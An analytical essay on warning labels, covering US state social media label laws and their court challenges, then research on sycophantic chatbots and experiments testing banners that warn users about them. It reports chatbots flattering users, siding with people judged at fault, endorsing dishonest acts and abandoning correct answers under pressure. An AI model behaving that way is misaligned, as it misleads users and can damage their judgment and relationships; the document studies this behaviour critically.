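In June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the US surgeon general, called for warning labels on social media in a *New York Times* essay. He argued that labels had helped to reduce smoking and would regularly remind families that social media "has not been proved safe" (Sternlicht, 2024, *Some child psychologists say U.S. surgeon general's call for social media warning*). He also cited a survey in which 76% of respondents said they would limit or monitor their children's use if the surgeon general issued a warning. A label could therefore work through parents even if teenagers ignored it, but adults who use chatbots don't have parents limiting their use.

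Congress has not acted on the proposal. Colorado's legislature had already passed a law on notices for minors that spring, and Minnesota, California and New York followed in 2025. *State Mandated Social Media Warning Labels Open New Front* (Ratnam, 2026) describes California's law as among the most prescriptive. Its label must cover a quarter of the screen when a minor first opens an app each day, and three-quarters after three hours of use.

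| State | Required content | When it appears | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Research-based information about effects on the developing brain and on young users' health; no fixed wording | For minors, after an hour's use in a day or between 10 pm and 6 am, then at least every 30 minutes; platforms may design an alternative | A judge blocked it in November 2025; the state has appealed |
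| Minnesota | Fixed text about anxiety, depression, diet, sleep and body image, with a crisis line | For users of all ages, at every visit, until they acknowledge the risk or leave | Took effect in July 2026, but the state agreed to delay enforcement while a judge considers the case |
| California | Fixed text saying that the surgeon general has warned of mental health harms | For minors, for 10 seconds at the first visit each day unless they dismiss it; after three hours, for 30 seconds with no way to dismiss it, then again every hour | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; an industry group sued in October 2026 |
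| New York | A warning about addictive features, such as endless scrolling; officials choose the wording | When a young user first uses such a feature, and periodically afterwards | The same group sued in November 2026 |

A teenager who spent four and three-quarter hours on one app would see three labels under California's law and at least eight under Colorado's pop-up option. Someone in Minnesota who checks an app 40 times a day would see 40 labels. In the app store experiment, habituation set in with far less frequent exposure, so Minnesota's label could quickly lose its effect.

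Minnesota has also struggled with the wording. Its first guidelines let platforms choose from several messages, including "When something feels wrong online, it probably is" (quoted in Brown, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning law faces First Amendment suit*). The Minnesota Department of Health's *Minnesota Social Media Mental Health Warning Label Guidelines* have since replaced these with one text, which opens with a notice that the state requires the message. The text attributes the harms to "too much" use without specifying how much that is. Its only advice is to contact a crisis line, which suits someone in despair but not someone who wants to scroll less.

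### Can a state make a company warn its users?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Courts are fairly lenient when a law makes a seller disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service. For most other compelled speech they apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to pursue it.

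NetChoice, a trade association that represents Meta, Google and other technology companies, has sued all four states. It won the first ruling, against Colorado. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge William Martínez rejected the state's argument that its notices were ordinary commercial disclosures, because the notices advertise nothing, concern social media in general rather than one product, and would probably drive users away. He saw them as opinions on a matter of social and scientific concern, so he applied strict scrutiny.

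Martínez accepted that protecting children's health is a compelling interest, but thought Colorado had less restrictive options. The state could encourage companies to add notices voluntarily or warn minors itself, as CPR News' *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025) reports. The ruling is preliminary, and 18 attorneys general have backed Colorado's appeal, according to *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office.

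Courts might block warning labels on social media even if they accept that the labels are commercial speech. Courts treat a statement as uncontroversial only if there is no good-faith scientific dispute about its truth. In 2024, a federal appeals court agreed with Texas that health warnings on pornography sites were commercial speech, but still blocked them because their claims about harm were contested.

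Courts may be more tolerant of laws that change the product. In August 2026 a judge refused to block a California law restricting personalised feeds for minors, reasoning that such a feed mirrors the user's interests and is not the company's speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Martínez had treated curating feeds as expression. If both decisions stand, a state could find it easier to alter a feed than to put a warning on it.

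The same questions would arise for chatbots. Brown lists OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a member of NetChoice. A statement that flattery damages friendships would also be easier to dispute than a statement that bleach burns eyes.

### The dispute about harm

Murthy relied partly on a 2019 study in which adolescents who used social media more were more likely to report mental health problems, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier problems. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, who support labels, think social media is a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health. The psychologist Chris Ferguson told Sternlicht that there was "really no good evidence" for Murthy's claims and called the campaign a moral panic. Another critic, Peter Gray, blames pressure at school.

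Much of the dispute is about cause and effect. Loneliness may lead a teenager to scroll more, or something else, such as trouble at home, could cause both. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though it found reasons to worry about particular harms.

Some studies can separate cause from effect. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) used the staggered arrival of Facebook at American colleges between 2004 and 2006, and found that the site worsened students' mental health by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a later experiment, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram.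 These effects are real but very small, though a small average effect can include serious harm to a few people. Both studies were of adults, and the platforms have changed a great deal since.

The evidence supports saying that social media "can harm some users" better than saying that it "causes depression". California's claim that social media has "not been proven safe" is accurate, but the same is true of many safe things. Wogalter and colleagues advise stating consequences explicitly, but a state that expects a lawsuit has good reason to hedge.

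### Fifteen messages and 1,012 young people

In September 2026, Anna Grummon and her colleagues published a test of possible social media warning labels in *JAMA Health Forum*. Grummon had earlier pooled the experiments on sugary drink warnings. The new study included 1,012 Americans, about half of them aged 13 to 17 and the rest 18 to 29. Each participant saw 15 messages in random order, laid out as if on an Instagram page, according to Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people's social media use*.

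Twelve of the messages were health warnings, two on each of six topics: addiction, body image, sleep, depression and anxiety, mental health harms in general, and the lack of proof that social media is safe. The thirteenth was California's label. The fourteenth, modelled on a TikTok prompt, suggested taking a break, and the last was a control message about seat belts. According to the trial's registration, *reactions to social media warning labels among teens and young adults*, the researchers also planned to compare AI-refined warnings with others.

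Participants rated how much each message discouraged them from wanting to use social media, and how much it increased their awareness of the harms. The results by topic were:

| Message | Participants' ratings |
|---|---|
| General mental health harms; depression and anxiety | Highest |
| Sleep; body image; not proven safe | Above the break prompt |
| California's label | Similar to other health warnings |
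| Addiction | Above the seat belt message, but not above the break prompt |
| Break prompt | Above the seat belt message |

Teenagers and young adults responded similarly. Grummon speculated that the mental health warnings did best because young people can see those harms "happening to my friends or to me". If so, a slow harm can be easy to picture once people know someone who has suffered it, but few chatbot users could name a friend harmed by a chatbot's flattery.

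In *Perceptions of plain packaging and health warning labels for cannabis*, young adults also gave an addiction warning a low rating for effectiveness. It averaged 3.9, the lowest of five topics, compared with 5.3 for a warning about brain development. Addiction may worry young people less than illness does, or they may already know about it. In another survey that Murthy cited, 83% of adolescents described themselves as at least slightly addicted to social media.

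According to Stanford's account, the warnings increased people's knowledge of the risks. But the awareness question measured whether people felt they had learned something, not what they knew before and after, so a confident but false label could also score well.

### From ratings to behaviour

Both questions measure perceived message effectiveness, not behaviour. A message about seat belts can hardly discourage anyone from using Instagram, so outscoring it is weak evidence that a warning works, and the break prompt is a fairer comparison. Participants also saw all the messages and could compare them, which can exaggerate the differences, as it did in the tobacco experiments.

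These ratings are somewhat related to later behaviour. In a 2020 review of studies that followed people over time, Noar and another group of colleagues found that smokers who rated anti-smoking messages as more effective were later more likely to intend to quit, and in some studies to have quit or cut down. But people who already want to quit may both rate messages highly and succeed more often, regardless of the messages' content.

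Designers need to know whether ratings can pick the better of two messages. Daniel O'Keefe tested this in 2018 with 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both expected and actual persuasiveness. The message people expected to be more persuasive was in fact more persuasive in 58% of pairs, only slightly better than chance. The researchers had mostly measured actual persuasiveness through attitudes and intentions, and behaviour is probably even harder to predict. The Stanford ratings are a reasonable way to discard weak wording, but they cannot show that the best-rated label would reduce scrolling.

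No published field trial has measured whether a mandatory health label reduces social media use. Grummon's team say they plan more extensive tests next, and no state has yet enforced a label that researchers could study. The nearest evidence comes from TikTok documents that NPR reported in 2024. When the company tested a tool that prompted teenagers after an hour of use, their average daily time on the app fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. The tool reminded teenagers of the time without naming a harm, so a health warning might do better.

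Since 2017, France has required a notice on advertisements that show models with digitally altered figures. The notice is meant to stop people from comparing themselves with impossible bodies, but Rachel Rodgers, a psychologist who studies body image, told Ratnam that people still compare themselves with the images.

### Is ignorance the problem?

Rodgers also doubts that teenagers would learn anything new from a label. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 48% of American teenagers said that social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14% said this of its effect on themselves. Some of those who didn't report a mostly negative effect on themselves may be right, since the harm could fall on a minority. Still, a label that repeats the general fact would not close that gap. In the same survey, 45% said they spent too much time on social media. These teenagers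 sound more like Ben, who wants to stop smoking and can't, than like Anna, who doesn't know the risk.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones for *Digital Addiction* (2022) and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a randomly chosen group $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use over 20 days, or $2.50 for each hour avoided. This group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a 39% reduction. After the payments stopped, the difference was 19 minutes a day for the first three weeks and 12 minutes for the next three. The reduction outlasted the payments, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

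A second random assignment tested self-control by letting some participants set daily time limits on each app, with any change taking effect the next day. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid participants to use the limits, and a person who was content with his use would have had no reason to set one. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

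That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the experiment ran in spring and summer 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. People may also simply want the remaining use, which is more than two-thirds of the total. Participants slightly but repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps in the coming weeks. A warning about depression would not correct that error, though a message about a person's own future use might.

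A pause before an app opens deals with habit more directly. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied *one sec*, an app that makes users wait a few seconds when they open an app they have chosen to restrict, then asks whether they still want to continue. Over six weeks, 280 users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open these apps, and in the sixth week they made 37% fewer attempts than in the first. The study had no control group. Its users had also installed *one sec* because they wanted to cut down, so other people would probably respond less.

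The researchers then tested the parts of the pause separately in an online experiment with 500 people. The chance to back out had the largest effect and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to think about their choice did not. Minnesota's label also interrupts users and makes them choose between continuing and leaving. If it reduced scrolling, the cause might be the interruption rather than the warning, and a trial would need to include a blank pop-up to separate the two effects.

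### Labels on false posts

Another kind of label on the same platforms, the notice that fact-checkers have found a post to be false, has had much better results. Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 American participants and found that, on average, these labels reduced belief in false headlines by 28% and willingness to share them by 25%. Even among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, belief fell by 13% and willingness to share by 17%. Most of the experiments used surveys rather than real feeds, so the sharing figures reflect intentions more than behaviour.

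A fact-check label can work much more easily than a health label. It concerns one claim that somebody has already checked, and it appears beside that claim while the reader is judging it. A reader who accepts it gives up almost nothing, since they only have to disbelieve one headline and can keep scrolling. A health label concerns the whole activity, and users can follow it only by giving up some of what they came for.

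General warnings about false news work less well. In a 2020 experiment, Katherine Clayton and colleagues found that telling people to beware of misleading articles reduced their belief in true headlines as well as false ones. The chatbot banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested is also a general warning, because it does not tell users which replies are flattering. A label on each flattering reply would be closer to a fact-check, but someone would have to judge the reply first, which in the quarrel over the weekend trip would mean hearing the friend's side.

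## What sycophantic and validating chatbots do to users

The argument's fourth premise is that sycophantic AI is a pleasant and slow harm. This is true only if chatbots often flatter people, people enjoy it, and it gradually hurts them. There is now good evidence that people enjoy flattery up to a point, but much weaker evidence that it gradually hurts them.

### How a chatbot learns to agree

Companies first train a chatbot to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then train it on example conversations that show how an assistant should answer, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they choose. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with users.

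In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Preference training may not be the main cause of sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested three families of small models whose developers publish a copy from every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of its scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. If the same is true of commercial chatbots, much of their flattery comes from example conversations that developers selected. But the GPT-4o episode suggests that users' ratings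 can make a commercial chatbot more sycophantic.

A friendly tone can also make a chatbot more agreeable. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports on five models that researchers retrained to sound warmer. The warm versions were about 40% more likely to reinforce users' false beliefs, and the difference was largest when the user's message expressed sadness. Versions retrained to sound colder were at least as accurate as the originals. People who turn to a chatbot for comfort may therefore get its least reliable answers.

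### How often chatbots flatter people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On general advice questions, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points.

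The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every writer to be at fault, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work. These rates exclude replies that took no clear position. On the general advice questions, a typical model took a clear position less than a third of the time.

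More recent models do much better on questions of fact. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never failed older sycophancy tests, such as a question with a false premise. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), the share of topics on which a model reversed its position ranged from 5.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 55.7% (Mistral 7B) across 17 models, and more capable models generally reversed less. Models can still give in to persistent users. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, simulated users repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4-mini's answers to factual questions. The model ended with the right answer 59.6% of the time, or 81.9% when instructed to put accuracy first.

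Sycophancy is harder to test for in quarrels because they have no agreed correct answer. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took Reddit quarrels in which the forum had blamed one of the two people, presented each quarrel once from each person's side, and counted how often a chatbot told both that they were not at fault. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 43% of quarrels in its consumer app and in 82.3% through the API, the connection that programmers use.

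Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek, and generally found more sycophancy in the apps than through the API, though DeepSeek was an exception. Most researchers test through the API, so they may underestimate how much flattery the public receives.

Some of what these tests count as sycophancy may do no harm. In one example from Klem and Peters, DeepSeek told someone whose wife had grown close to a colleague that it was natural to feel a bit jealous or threatened. This is emotional validation, and a good friend might say the same. There is better evidence of a problem when a chatbot tells each side of the same quarrel that they were not at fault.

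Anthropic sampled about 639,000 people's chats with Claude from March and April 2026 and selected those that asked for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), 9% of these conversations contained sycophancy, rising to 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic also reports that its Opus 4.7 model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and its automatic grader, like the chatbot, had only the user's account of each conflict.

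Newer models are not always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy rose from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5, then fell back to about its earlier level in Gemini 3.0. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. The man who left his friend out of the weekend trip is asking about one of the subjects on which chatbots flatter most, but how much they flatter him will depend on the model and the app.

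### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people, comparing replies that endorsed the user's actions with replies that disapproved of them. In the first two, participants imagined being the person a Reddit forum had judged wrong in one of four quarrels, then read a single reply. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants then rated how strongly they believed they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

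| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel; replies warm or machine-like | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel; replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel; live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The figures are differences between ratings after endorsing replies and ratings after disapproving ones. The effects were smallest in the live chat, about one point out of seven for being right and half a point for repair. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

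Participants still preferred the endorsing replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted the endorsing chatbot more. In the first and third experiments, they were also about 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

In the second experiment, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply. They trusted this supposed person's integrity about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than the others trusted the AI's. But the label did not significantly change how much the reply affected participants' view of the quarrel. A disclosure such as "this chatbot is AI" could likewise lower people's opinion of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them.

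These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they cannot show whether the endorsing replies made people more certain or the disapproving ones made them less certain. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with 1,099 people that did include a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from candid replies making people doubt themselves. Someone who was in the wrong is still worse off without those doubts.

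Nobody could check who was at fault in the real quarrels, either. Some participants may have owed no apology, so their being less willing to apologise was not a harm. The main outcomes were what participants said they intended to do, straight after one session, so they don't show whether anyone lost a friend.

### When useful advice outweighs flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann studied choices, many with real money at stake. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest a sum or how much of $3 to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning on each decision. They then made it, either right away or after talking for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot or an especially sycophantic one.

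The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no conversation did. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The especially sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not push them significantly further apart than no conversation did. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

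The chatbot probably mixed flattery with useful information. It can give an investor new information about investing, but it has only the man's own account of the weekend trip, so it has less information to offset the flattery. This might explain why these results differ so much from those of Cheng and colleagues, though Conlon and Schwardmann also had no disapproving chatbot for comparison.

A chatbot can mislead people without praising them if it selects evidence to suit their ideas. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot offered another sequence that fitted the rule.

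Suppose the true rule is "any three even numbers," a player guesses "even numbers going up by two," and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. This example fits both rules, so it cannot rule out the wrong one, and it can make even a careful reasoner more confident in the guess. With numbers from 1 to 20, only 8 sequences fit the guess, while 1,000 fit the true rule. If the player wrongly assumes that the chatbot ignored the guess and picked at random from the sequences that fit the rule, 8-10-12 is 125 times as likely under the guess as under the true rule. A player who began by thinking the two rules equally likely would then be about 99% sure of the wrong one.

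Of the players who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions, 5.9% found the rule, and their confidence rose by about 5 points out of 100 on average. Among those who saw sequences from a random list, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 57 points. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the chatbot may have treated a player's guess as a request for examples that fit it, which would be more a misunderstanding than flattery, though the effect on the player would be the same.

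### Can people tell?

Bo and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot went along with students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. With the correcting chatbot, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 4.8% with the agreeable one. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

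In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 24 students (71%) did not mention a difference in how agreeable the chatbots were. Some noticed that one chatbot gave them worse advice, but blamed their own questions. The interviews also suggest that knowing about sycophancy in general does little to help people notice it. Twelve students described everyday chatbots contradicting themselves to agree with a user, but eight of them missed the agreeableness in the experiment. The sample was small, and the researchers had not told the students to look for a difference.

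People can also mistake agreement for fairness. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, most of whom discussed politics with chatbots. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them. They saw that chatbot as unbiased, and one that challenged them as highly biased. A user warned about biased chatbots may therefore distrust one that challenges them and trust a sycophantic one.

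The third of these experiments tested two components of sycophancy separately, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. Some chatbots gave one-sided facts, while others only validated the participant. Participants' opinions became more extreme mainly because of the one-sided facts, while they enjoyed the chatbots mainly because of the validation.

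This is a problem for the fourth premise, because it suggests that the part of sycophancy users enjoy is not the part that harms them. If the result holds for personal advice, a company could keep the kind words and add the other side of the story. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that standard chatbots, which were not told to flatter or challenge users, had no effect on political attitudes in this research.

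People notice some flattery. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either adopted their opinion or kept to a balanced view. Adopting the user's opinion made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust in it, but increased trust in the neutral one. A warning about flattery could lead people to watch for compliments and miss a chatbot that agrees with them in a neutral tone.

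More flattery does not always please users more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the sycophantic versions of the chatbot did no better with users than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Companies may already be supplying about as much flattery as most users want.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also found little harm. The 200 people who discussed policy with a chatbot changed their opinions about as often with the ordinary version as with the objective one, and another 198 people wrote emails of similar quality after feedback from either version. People lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one, which was the clearest sign of a benefit from candour. The researchers measured the chatbots'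 accuracy in separate automated tests, so their results do not show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers.

### Three weeks of being understood

Researchers have to follow people over time to look for a slow harm. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

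By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of seven), though they did not spend less time with others. The researchers suggest that satisfaction fell because the sycophantic chatbot made people feel almost as understood as their friends and family did. Friends and family scored 0.56 points higher than the neutral chatbot on feeling understood, but only 0.13 points higher than the sycophantic one.

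This is the most direct evidence that sycophancy is a slow harm, but it is weak. The difference in satisfaction was small, it was an exploratory measure rather than one of the study's main outcomes, and three weeks is a short time in a friendship. The shift towards seeking advice from the chatbot appeared early and then held steady. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI once had to make less flattering, and the researchers chose topics where agreement was likely to be unwise. A current chatbot answering ordinary questions could have a smaller effect.

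The evidence that sycophancy feels good is stronger. In another of the group's experiments, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one gave it higher ratings for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making them feel valued (by 0.73), but about the same ratings for practical advice. When 500 other people tried three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful.

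These people do not seem to have mistaken comfort for expertise. Someone lying awake after a quarrel may want to feel understood before working out who was right, and feeling better that night is a benefit even if nothing else changes. Over the three weeks, people felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the others, although their general emotional well-being was no different. A user like Carla, who knows what she is getting, could reasonably accept being slightly less satisfied with her friends for that comfort.

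The neutral chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' study affirmed neither people's feelings nor their actions, so the study did not test how much of the comfort would remain if a chatbot validated feelings but stayed neutral about actions. A reply such as "of course you were hurt, but your friend may have been too" might keep most of the benefit.

### Deaths, delusions and ordinary users

Some harms linked to chatbots are obvious. Yang and colleagues list cases of reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, some of which led to lawsuits against OpenAI. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued another company, Character.AI, over her son's suicide. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, which denied in court that ChatGPT had caused his death.

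A lawsuit cannot show how often such things happen, and it is hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to the death of someone already in distress. Surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that unhappy people may talk to chatbots more.

The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports less extreme cases from an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. The conversations rarely undermined users' ability to make their own decisions, but when they did, users at first rated them positively, so serious harm can also feel like a benefit at the time.

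The deaths give people a failure they can imagine, which slow harms usually don't. But ordinary users may think it could never happen to them, much as Weinstein's students were optimistic about their health and many American teenagers are about social media. None of these chatbot experiments tests whether users think this. A researcher could test it by showing some users a news report of a death, then asking how likely they thought a chatbot was to harm them in a crisis and in an everyday quarrel.

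If users do think this way, they may be right about the tragedy but still misjudge their own risk. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery influenced people with many different personalities and attitudes to AI, and in the three-week study its effects were not concentrated among people with few social ties. Users could easily picture a suicide described in a warning, but the man with the hurt friend would learn very little from it about the harm he is likely to face.

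## Experiments that warn users about a chatbot

According to the argument, warnings about sycophantic AI will do little. In 2026 several teams tested this by comparing people who saw a warning with people who saw none. In an experiment with a sycophantic chatbot, warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. Another team found that a short warning cut a chatbot's influence by about half, but that chatbot argued with its users instead of flattering them.

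### Three banners above a real quarrel

The banner over the conversation about the weekend trip comes from an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who recruited 2,800 people online and analysed the answers of 2,610. Participants read short descriptions of four kinds of dispute, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business. Only those who had experienced something very similar continued, and they discussed their own dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that took their side. The researchers also told the model not to suggest any step, such as an apology, unless the user asked about it.

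About a quarter of the participants saw no banner. The rest saw the AI disclosure, the warning about agreement, or the longer version that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The banner stayed above the chat throughout.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and answered questions about the dispute. One question was whether their own behaviour had been right or wrong. Three others measured their willingness to repair the relationship, covering whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table shows how each group differed from the group with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

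| Outcome | AI disclosure | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Perceived objectivity | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.15* | −0.11* |
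| Perceived quality of its replies | Less than 0.08 either way | No significant change | −0.14* |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | Less than 0.08 either way | No significant change | No significant change |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

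The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on any outcome. Participants presumably already knew they were talking to an AI. The Decoder notes that in the earlier experiment on imagined quarrels, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken the reply's effect either.

The two explicit banners made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. But people who saw them felt just as understood as those who saw no banner, and were about as sure they were right and as willing to make amends.

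In an article from Stanford (2026), the linguist Dan Jurafsky, who worked on this experiment and the earlier ones, said that users know chatbots flatter them but don't know that flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. If warnings fail because users lack this knowledge, the longest banner should have worked best, since only it mentions harm. It did no better than the shorter warning on either question about the dispute. But it describes the harm vaguely, and a more specific warning that users become less willing to apologise might work better.

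### How much the null result rules out

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that a warning does nothing, or that the experiment was too small to detect its effect. To account for this, Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that the smallest effect they would care about was 0.15 standard deviations. They would conclude that a banner reduced the chatbot's influence if the 95% interval excluded zero in the right direction, and that it failed to do so only if the interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations.

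None of the six results on influence shows a benefit, but by this rule only two show that a banner failed. For willingness to repair, the intervals rule out an improvement of 0.15 for both the AI disclosure and the longest banner, but not for the shorter warning. For belief in being right, where a lower score is an improvement, the intervals allow improvements of 0.15, 0.19 and 0.20. The abstract accurately says that explicit labels do "not reliably reduce" the chatbot's influence, but the introduction's claim that labels "do not reduce users' susceptibility" is stronger than the data support.

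With about 650 people per group, the experiment had close to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15. The longest banner's estimated effect on people's belief that they were right was 0.09, and the experiment had less than a 40% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An 80% chance would have required about 1,900 people per group.

It is hard to say whether such an effect would be worth having. If ratings of being right have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be about 0.14 points, and the largest effect within the interval would be 0.3 points. In the earlier live chats about real quarrels, people who used an endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on being right than people who used a disapproving one. On these assumptions, the longest banner could remove none of that difference or almost a third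 of it.

The gap between perception and influence is also less clear than it looks. The longest banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and belief in being right by 0.09. Only the first fall is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. Ibrahim and colleagues also applied a looser rule to perceptions, counting any statistically significant fall, however small. The evidence is better for a gap between moral trust, which fell by 0.16 with the longest banner, and willingness to repair, which did not change.

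Two features of the design could have hidden a benefit of the warning banners. Every group used the sycophantic chatbot, so its influence on users, which a banner was meant to reduce, can't be measured from this experiment. The chatbot also sided with every user, including those who had behaved well. An ideal warning would make only the users who were in the wrong less sure of themselves, so its average effect would be smaller than its effect on those users.

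A change in perception might still protect people from a slow harm. Users who trust a chatbot less and consult it about fewer quarrels receive less flattery over a year, even if each conversation influences them as much as before. The explicit banners did make people say they were less likely to return. But this was only an intention stated after one conversation, and a banner that people see every day may soon lose its effect.

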